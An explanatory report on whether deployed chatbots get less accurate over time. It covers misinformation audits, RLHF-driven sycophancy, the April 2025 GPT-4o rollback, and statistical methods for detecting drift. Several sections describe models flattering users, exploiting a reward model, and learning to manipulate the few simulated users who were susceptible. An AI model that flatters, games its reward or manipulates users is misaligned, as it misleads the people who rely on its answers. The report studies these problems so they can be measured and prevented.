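Chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025). The Decoder notes that the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year, so the increase may not reflect a severe loss of accuracy. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives the results for July 2025.

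| Audit | Debunked the claim | Repeated the claim | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 51% | 18% | 31% |
| July 2025 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| August 2025 | 65% | 35% | 0% |

Between the two Augusts, correct answers rose by 14 percentage points and false ones by 17. If the chatbots had handled the prompts they already answered exactly as before, the whole change would have come from the 31% they used to decline, and they would have got a little over half of those wrong. The true split is unknown because NewsGuard uses new claims each time. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the result to developers' decisions to make chatbots respond to more prompts and to give them access to the web. Both changes also made the products more useful and accurate for some prompts.

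Whether this counts as getting worse depends on how bad a refusal is. Someone checking whether a news story was true was more likely to get a correct answer in 2025, but also more likely to get a false one. The old refusals may have been safer for people who can't tell correct answers from false ones.

The figures also vary too much to show a trend. The share of false answers rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, nearly as much as in the whole year. False answers and refusals together fell from 40% in June to 25% in July. Each audit tests only ten claims, so one claim that every chatbot repeats adds ten points. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of a little over 28% for January 2026, so the rate had not kept climbing. Two of the three prompt styles are also deliberately difficult, and none of these percentages measure how often chatbots are wrong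 in ordinary use.

NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR compared chatbots with the search engines people would otherwise use (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026). They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In July 2026 they put these 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to several search engines.

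The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search results, which counted as failing only when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that some search engines place above the results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed on most. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context.

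The quality of the pages seems to matter. When Anthropic's Claude failed to debunk a story, its answer cited state-aligned sites more often than when it succeeded. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give false information more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Propagandists can create these conditions cheaply. NewsGuard says that a pro-Russian group of sites called the Pravda Network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, many of them AI-generated, to spread 207 false claims, which is more than 17,000 articles per claim.

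Still, NPR classified the sources by their links to governments, not by whether a machine had written them, so the experiment doesn't show how many failures came from machine-written pages. A search-based answer can also be wrong when the pages are right. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries had no support in the sources cited. Most of these claims merely lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were invented.

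Errors that come from search can disappear as quickly as they arrive. NewsGuard warns that repeating an audit weeks later will probably produce different answers, partly because chatbots have begun to cite reliable reports published in the meantime. Retraining can also pass on corrections. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers about a false claim once the articles enter its training data. Until then, a mistake in the model's weights remains, and the microscopy phrase lasted from GPT-3 to GPT-4o.

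## Does training on user reactions reward agreement over truth?

Users can also pass errors on to later models if developers train on their reactions. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The chatbot can agree or correct them, and some people will reward it for agreeing. A model trained to earn more of these rewards may become more sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters users even when this makes its answers less accurate.

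### How reactions become a reward signal

Users don't rate every answer, so developers usually train a reward model to predict how people would react to any given one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. Meta also recorded what users did after each reply and trained programs to predict, for instance, whether someone would give a thumbs-up or write back within ten minutes. User behaviour was a noisy signal, so the annotators' choices supplied most of the reward. Meta also can't tell from a thumbs-up or a quick reply whether the character's statement was true.

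The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which chooses the rewards so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B))).

If 62% of people prefer an agreeable falsehood to a correction, the falsehood gets a reward 0.5 higher. Training can turn this mild preference into a large change in behaviour.

### How a small preference grows

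In the standard method, training increases the reward but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If this works perfectly, the result for any question is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the model change a lot. (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula but define β the other way up. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

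Suppose a model gives the agreeable falsehood 20% of the time and a correction 80% of the time, and β is 0.25. A reward advantage of 0.5 for the falsehood multiplies its odds by exp(0.5 / 0.25), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85, so the model now gives the falsehood about 65% of the time. Training longer won't raise that share, because the penalty now balances the reward. But if the next update starts from the new model and uses the same reward, the odds multiply by 7.4 again and the share reaches about 93%.

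| Updates | Each starts from the newest model | The same, but the reward advantage halves each time | Each starts from the original model | Agreeing with a falsehood costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 20% |
| 2 | 93% | 83% | 65% | 20% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% | 65% | 20% |

The advantage might shrink as users tire of flattery or find out that the answers were wrong. If it halves every time, the share levels off at 93%. Going back to the original model before each update stops the growth after one step, if the reward stays the same.

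The last column uses a remedy from Shapira and colleagues, who derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement with false beliefs from rising. In this example, the penalty equals the reward advantage. The researchers didn't train a model with it, and it relies on a program that can recognise when an answer endorses a false belief, which is hard when the agreement is only implied.

They also point out that a single update hardly affects a model that almost always gives the right answer. If the model gives the falsehood once in a thousand answers, one update in the example raises the rate to about seven in a thousand. But after three updates, each applied to the newest version of the model, the rate is 29%, so a test after the first update could easily miss the problem.

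The average reward doesn't always predict the direction of the change, either. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 0.3, while nine in ten agreeable falsehoods get 0 and the tenth gets 2, perhaps because it is unusually charming. Falsehoods then average 0.2, less than corrections. With a β of 5, their share falls slightly, from 20% to 19.8%. With a β of 0.25, it rises to 96%, because the model learns to produce the high-reward falsehoods.

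### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product followed an update to GPT-4o, the model OpenAI then used in ChatGPT. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. A few days later, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

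OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the use of more recent data and changes to memory. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

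An invented example shows how training on user reactions could reward agreement over truth. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than an agreeable falsehood, while user clicks score the falsehood 1 higher. If clicks get 10% of the weight, the correction's combined score is 0.17 higher, and training with a β of 0.25 reduces the falsehood's share from 20% to 11%. If clicks get 30%, the falsehood's combined score is 0.09 higher, and the same training raises its share from 20% to 26%, even though the main signal still scores the correction higher.

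Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial wasn't an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks that the new signal rewarded.

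By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when user trials looked good.

The case clearly shows that an update made a product more sycophantic. The evidence that user ratings caused this is weaker, since OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change. It also gave no error rates, so we don't know how much correctness fell. The increase in sycophancy came with a single update, so it was a regression rather than gradual drift.

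Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, later tested 14 models with and without a short profile of the user placed before the question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of seven percentage points and a range of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were fictional and the questions were designed to provoke agreement, so the rates in everyday use may differ. But the experiment shows that a product can become more sycophantic without any change to the model's weights.

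### Does a friendlier model make more mistakes?

People may reward a friendly tone rather than agreement itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether friendliness alone can make answers less correct. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models of roughly 8 to 70 billion weights on the rewritten replies.

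The researchers asked the models 500 trivia questions, 500 about common misconceptions, 500 from medical exams and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. Before the training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Afterwards they were 8.6 percentage points higher on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average for plain questions was 7.4. The increase was larger when users expressed sadness or stated a wrong belief.

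| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm style was probably responsible. In a control experiment, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, and the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

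On standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. So a developer who relied on these tests could release a friendlier model without noticing that it made more mistakes with sad or misinformed users.

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train the models on ratings, so their experiment can't show that user feedback makes models warmer. It does show that training a model to be friendlier can make it less accurate, even if the developer never rewards false statements. Developers may be able to avoid this loss, for example by training on replies that disagree kindly, but the researchers didn't settle whether that would work.

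### Do people really prefer agreeable answers?

Shapira and colleagues tested how publicly available reward models score answers to questions that contain a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average.

On most questions, though, the reward favoured the truth. When the researchers had a model write more candidate answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on the questions where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. The same training could therefore correct some misconceptions and strengthen others, with little change in the average.

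Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked directly at the human choices behind such rewards by grading answers in three collections of human comparisons and checking whether people had picked the more agreeable one.

| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
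| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

They call the overall preference weak and note that it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. But even a weak preference can matter under strong training. When two answers in Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward advantage of 0.36, which would raise the share of more agreeable answers from 20% to 51% with a β of 0.25. With the Community Alignment figures, the share would rise only to 27%. These calculations treat all claims alike, so they don't predict how often a model would endorse false ones.

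The bias towards agreement also seems to depend on who rates the answers. When users made invalid moral claims or misjudged their dealings with other people, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may hold the false belief. They haven't tested this, but it would apply to thumbs-up clicks, which come from the person who asked.

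A developer can also have an AI model do the rating, but its instructions may accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 qualities likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness. They then trained a small Llama model with AI judges told to reward these qualities or, in matched runs, their opposites. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when judges rewarded the qualities and 36.9% when they rewarded the opposites. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. With 20 randomly selected qualities, rewarding the quality rather than its opposite sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

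### Does sycophancy begin before preference training?

If human ratings were the main source of sycophancy, it should increase sharply when developers train a model on people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, teaches a model to imitate example answers. The table gives sycophancy scores for the base model, after fine-tuning, and after preference training. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

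| Test | SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) | Tülu 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer under pressure | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

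Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly arises before preference training. Fine-tuning also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. The datasets that most strongly activated a pattern linked to sycophancy inside the models were all fine-tuning data.

The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, which agreed with users' opinions 11.7 points more often after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't prevent flattery on questions that have no correct answer.

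Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models with seven or eight billion parameters, sometimes putting a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B", before the question. Every base model shifted towards the suggested answer and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong.

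Later training made the models more certain of their answers, so the same suggestion changed fewer answers. Suppose a suggestion reduces a right answer's lead over a wrong one by two points on a model's internal scale. A model that started with a three-point lead would keep its answer, but one that started with a one-point lead would change it. A test that only counts changed answers would therefore rate the more certain model as less sycophantic, even though the suggestion influenced both equally.

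The other behaviour is giving up an answer when a user objects. The researchers questioned the model's answer without offering a reason or an alternative. Base models mostly kept their right answers, but versions with later training abandoned them more often, even after supervised fine-tuning alone. Further preference training reduced the problem in Tülu 3 but not in OLMo 2.

The two papers report different results for the Llama base model that Tülu 3 started from, probably because they put different pressure on it. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, including ones with arguments and citations, and the model scored 59% on giving up right answers. Yao and colleagues found that it abandoned at most about a fifth of its right answers after a simple objection with no arguments or citations. When their user named a specific wrong answer, the model switched to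 it about half the time. Both papers found that preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give in than fine-tuning alone.

So preference training isn't necessary for sycophancy and doesn't always increase it. But human preferences may have influenced the models earlier, during fine-tuning. Many of the fine-tuning examples in the study by Yang and colleagues came from more advanced models that had gone through preference training, so the smaller models could have learned sycophancy from them. The results also don't rule out OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o. The preference data for these open models were fixed collections of comparisons, while OpenAI had added clicks from ChatGPT users as an extra reward. That kind of reward can increase sycophancy regardless of which training stage first produced it.

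### What happens over many updates?

A feedback loop exists when a model's behaviour shapes the data used to train its successor. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, found that biases grow less when a model gives different answers in the same proportions as its training data. Suppose 60% of a dataset gives answer A to a question and 40% gives B. A model that reproduces this mixture leaves the balance unchanged. If the model instead always answers A, and the next dataset is half its output and half the original data, the share of A rises to 80%. Training on ratings can have a similar effect, because it concentrates a model's output on the answers that people like best.

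The harm may also fall on only a few users. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on reactions from simulated users. Even when only 2% responded well to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the others. If every answer to that 2% became false, overall accuracy would fall by at most two percentage points. Extra safety training and AI judges helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

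In a rare account of many real updates, Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of Meta's social chatbot, eight of which Meta released after the public launch in July 2024. Before each release, Meta compared the new version with the current one for a week. In seven of the eight comparisons, people used the new version more.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model trained on user conversations rated its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with a usual 50% to 65%. But a reward model trained on internal conversations rated them higher only 43.7% of the time, and users engaged less deeply. The chatbot also used far more emojis. Meta concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model. It set a limit of 65% for later versions and adjusted its annotation guidelines and training data. Engagement then improved again, so this was one bad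 update followed by a recovery, as with GPT-4o.

Two features of the process may have limited compounding. Training began from Meta's Llama 3.1 model, although the examples came from more recent versions and conversations. Meta also updated the reward model as it collected new comparisons, because an old one soon predicted new choices poorly. The reward model from September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the annotators' choices in its own batch of written conversations but only 57.2% in October's.

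The evidence on correctness is less complete. Version 7, the last before launch, scored lower than Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size on all eight benchmarks. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, it got 50.5% right, compared with Llama's 68.0%. But most scores had been stable or rising since version 2, so the gap looks more like a result of turning a general assistant into a social companion than a loss that grew with each update. The published benchmark comparison stops at version 7, before Meta began training on large-scale public traffic. The measures that cover all 15 versions include emojis, tone and refusals, but not factual correctness.

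Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no upward trend in sycophancy over time across 102 models from 17 companies. They sent each model the same 60 opening messages, which asked for help with decisions such as how to invest money, and measured how far each reply favoured what the user was already inclined to do.

They also tested whether users want more sycophancy. In an experiment with 1,500 people, the standard chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. People found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Despite its bias, the standard chatbot slightly improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. These results make it less likely that user demand will push developers towards ever more flattery, though a single conversation can't show what people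 would prefer after months of use.

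## How could a slow loss of accuracy be detected?

Meta's published figures don't show whether its social chatbot got more facts wrong after launch. The obvious check is to ask every version the same questions and count the right answers. But drift might lower the score by only half a point per version, and many other things can change it by more.

### What a sound test keeps the same

The test questions must be the same each time, because a harder set would lower the score of an unchanged model. The model must also not have been trained on them. Suppose a model's real accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, but 50 of the 1,000 test questions have leaked onto the web and the new version has learned the answers. It gets about 750 of the other 950 right and all 50 of the leaked ones, so its score is still 80%. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily test of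 about 100 everyday tasks, with the questions kept private to avoid this problem.

Some test questions are faulty from the start. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks. Its automated review flagged 200 tasks as broken, and human reviewers identified 249. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. If the human count is right, only 482 tasks were sound, so these models must have passed at least 105 broken ones. A later version could fail some of those broken tasks and score lower without being any worse at programming.

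Test results also depend on settings, such as how much a model reasons before it answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan measured harmful tendencies, not correctness, but an accuracy test that used only one setting could miss a change in the same way. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends also recording the model version, numerical precision, batch size and hardware, and rerunning a fixed set of questions whenever one of them changes. Customers of a hosted model usually can't control the precision.

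Because models choose their words partly at random, one attempt per question isn't enough. An unchanged model that gets a question right 70% of the time has a 21% chance of answering it correctly in March and wrongly in June. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, gave an unchanged model 40 hard mathematics and programming problems twice, and it got the same result on only 31. Repeated attempts average out this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats separately. A thousand history questions are only a sample of what people might ask about history, and asking each one ten times doesn't make the sample more representative.

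Researchers should test a frozen reference model alongside each new version. Its weights and software stay the same, so if its score falls too, something is wrong with the test. Kaplan included a comparison in which the true difference had to be zero. The comparison exposed two defects in the experiment that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. Researchers should also check that the test can detect a loss they have caused on purpose.

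The scoring rule is the easiest part to change by accident. GardenBench counts an answer as wrong if it includes extra text, even when the answer is right, and Anthropic's models often added their reasoning despite instructions not to. If an update made a model add such text more often, its score would fall even if its answers were just as accurate.

Many companies use one AI model to grade another's answers, and they replace this judge when a newer one comes out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of three open models graded the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Newer judges aren't reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judge upgrades and found that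 only one brought a robust improvement over the previous version.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already graded and having the current AI judge grade them again at regular intervals. If its grades move relative to the human ones, the judge has changed. When Li replaced one Google model with another as the judge, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. Researchers can also save the answers from every version of a model and have a single judge grade the old and new ones together.

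### How many questions does it take?

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 79%. We want a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If each version answers its own random set of questions, each set needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21) / 0.01² ≈ 25,600 questions.

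The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures the random variation in the two scores, and 0.01 is the size of the fall.

If both versions answer the same questions, only the questions on which one is right and the other wrong contribute to the difference. If this happens on 3% of the questions, the test needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.03 / 0.01² ≈ 2,350 questions.

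About 70 outcomes would then differ. The new version would incorrectly answer 47 questions that the old one got right and correctly answer 23 that the old one got wrong.

| Outcomes that differ | Questions needed to detect a fall of 1 point | Questions needed to detect a fall of half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,350 | 9,400 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 31,400 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 62,700 |

A figure of 3% is realistic only for a small change to a model that answers consistently. The unchanged model in Kaplan's experiment differed from itself on 9 of 40 problems, or 22.5%. At that rate, a test with one attempt per question would need about 17,600 questions to detect a one-point fall. With ten attempts per question, about 1,800 questions would be enough, provided the fall was similar on all of them. The total number of answers is about the same, but repeated attempts still help because good questions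 are usually harder to get than answers.

A slow decline is easier to detect by comparing versions several releases apart. If a model loses half a percentage point of accuracy with each version, and consecutive versions' results differ on 10% of questions, detecting the loss from one version to the next takes 31,400 questions. After six such steps the loss is three points, and comparing the first version with the latest takes only about 1,700 questions, even if their results differ on 20% of questions. A company that compares each version only with the previous one, as Cursor might before a release, could therefore find no significant regression at any step of a long decline. Comparing against the first version requires access to it or its saved answers, and companies regularly retire old models.

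### Why informal trials can't settle it

Suppose a model that gets 80% of questions right on average is tested on 20 questions in March and another 20 in June. Even if the model hasn't changed, there is about a one in six chance that it will get at least three fewer right in June, which looks like a fall of at least 15 percentage points. With 100 questions each time, accuracy would have to fall from 80% to about 62% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

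GardenBench shows the same difficulty in an organised test. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues tested most models daily from 17 to 31 August 2026, giving each model one attempt per task. Scores moved enough to change the rankings, but no model showed a consistent trend. The researchers suggest that models may both improve and get worse after release. That may be true, but if a fifth of the outcomes vary between runs, an unchanged model's score on 100 tasks will typically move by four or five points from one day to the next.

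Frequent checking also produces false alarms. A common practice is to repeat an ordinary statistical test every time a new result comes in. When Li tried this with a 5% threshold, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each repetition was another chance of a false alarm.

Published rankings can be just as uncertain. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed nine models' scores on the MMLU exam questions and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with 322 questions, could reliably separate its top five systems only if they were at least 3.6 points apart, but the largest gap between them was 2.8 points.

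### A test for whether a model has got worse

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, published in February 2026 by Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon, describes a method for paired questions that counts only those that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the two versions are equally accurate, each of these questions is like a coin toss, equally likely to favor either version. In the example above, 47 of 70 such questions went against the new version. A fair coin would come up heads at least 47 times in 70 tosses only about 0.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

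The researchers tested the method on a Llama model with eight billion weights, using 25,282 questions. They began with changes that should have been harmless, such as running the same test again or using different hardware. These changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of the outcomes, because small rounding differences can add up and alter an answer, but the method did not flag a loss of accuracy.

They then tested ways to make a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. One changed 9.0% of the outcomes and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, and the method flagged it. Another changed 8.7% of the outcomes without lowering accuracy, so two models can give different answers on many questions and still be equally accurate.

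The researchers emphasise that their method flagged a fall of 0.3 points in a model with 70 billion weights, which answered about 20,000 questions. This result is less reliable than the 0.79-point one. By the researchers' formula, a test of this size would catch a real fall of 0.3 points only about two times in three. They also combine the results in three ways and raise an alarm if any one crosses the 5% threshold, so the overall false-alarm rate can exceed 5%. By that rule, the method also flagged a fall of 0.11 points in the smaller model, though the test that pooled all the questions did not.

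In one case, a model's accuracy dropped from 57% to 18% after compression. When the researchers spot-checked the same compressed model in different software, the drop was much smaller, which pointed to a bug in the first program.

To save money, Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out questions whose outcome never changes. On one exam, 5,604 of 12,032 questions had the same outcome in all ten of their trial runs. Leaving them out works for comparing a model with a compressed copy, but it may be risky for tracking accuracy over several years, because a later version could lose a fact that every current version gets right.

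### Detecting changes from outside

Checking whether a hosted model has changed costs much less than checking whether it has got worse. Some companies return the logarithms of a model's highest next-token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these to monitor 189 endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one company. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, this costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for an hourly test with 100 algebra questions.

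The researchers found 37 probable changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is partly because companies that mainly host such models ran 152 of the 189 endpoints, but their endpoints also changed about four times as often per year of monitoring as those of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and didn't monitor Anthropic or Google.

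None of these 37 changes is evidence of a decline. The first token after "x" doesn't show whether a model answers questions correctly, and each change could have come from new weights or from the serving layer. Either could have made the answers better, worse or neither. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts text into tokens. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two said they couldn't share details.

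The method is also poorly suited to finding drift because it compares the last 24 hourly results with the 24 before them and flags only large jumps. If a model changed slightly every day, no two neighbouring days would differ by much. Comparing each day with a fixed starting period would detect the gradual change, though it wouldn't show whether the answers had got worse.

A later method works without the probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, so that a tiny change to the model can change which one it favours. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One was confirmed by the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion weights to a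 newer one with 14 billion. The newer model may well have given better answers.

### What companies disclose

Outsiders would have less need for such methods if companies showed which model they had tested and which one they were serving. Abraham and Bucknall assessed this at nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about what companies disclose after release.

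| What the developer does | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned names | 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Has terms of service that leave outsiders free to run benchmarks | 3 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated | 0 |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. Only Anthropic names the snapshot, but some of its figures are the highest scores from several internal versions.

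A matching name doesn't prove that a model is unchanged. Customers can't inspect the weights, the system prompt or the filters, so they have to trust the provider. The hosting company Replicate partly solves this problem by identifying each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a changed version gets a different code.

One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scorecard covers safety evaluations, but published accuracy scores have the same weakness. If a company reports 80% on a test and an outsider later measures 79% on the same questions, the model may have changed, or the company may have tested a different snapshot or used different settings.

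### Claiming drift and ruling it out

Showing drift requires a loss of accuracy that builds up over several versions on the same test while a frozen reference model's score holds steady. A single significant drop is evidence of a regression, but it could be a false alarm if someone ran many tests. At a 5% significance level, 20 tests of an unchanged model will produce one false alarm on average. Even a well-measured decline wouldn't show that training data caused it.

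Ruling out drift is also hard, because a small test will usually find no significant difference whether or not accuracy has fallen. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating such a result as proof that two models are equal. Suppose two versions get the same score on 1,000 questions, but on 10% of them one version is right and the other wrong. The 90% confidence interval for the true difference then runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 1.6, which is wide enough to include the total of three successive half-point losses. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take about 10,800 questions. Kaplan recommends deciding in advance how small a loss would still matter, and calling two models equivalent only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

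An average can hide a loss in one subject as well as a loss of the tail. In one of Li's simulations, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected a mild decline in a single topic, but a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, however many answers it checked within the range tested.

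## When deployed models did get worse, what was the cause?

The most widely quoted decline in a deployed model is several years old. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4, one of the two models then behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with those figures.

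All 500 numbers were prime, however, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. They argued that the model's default guess had switched from prime to composite, and that it had been bad at the task both times.

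For the revised paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own.

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes identified correctly | 488 of 500 | 12 of 500 |
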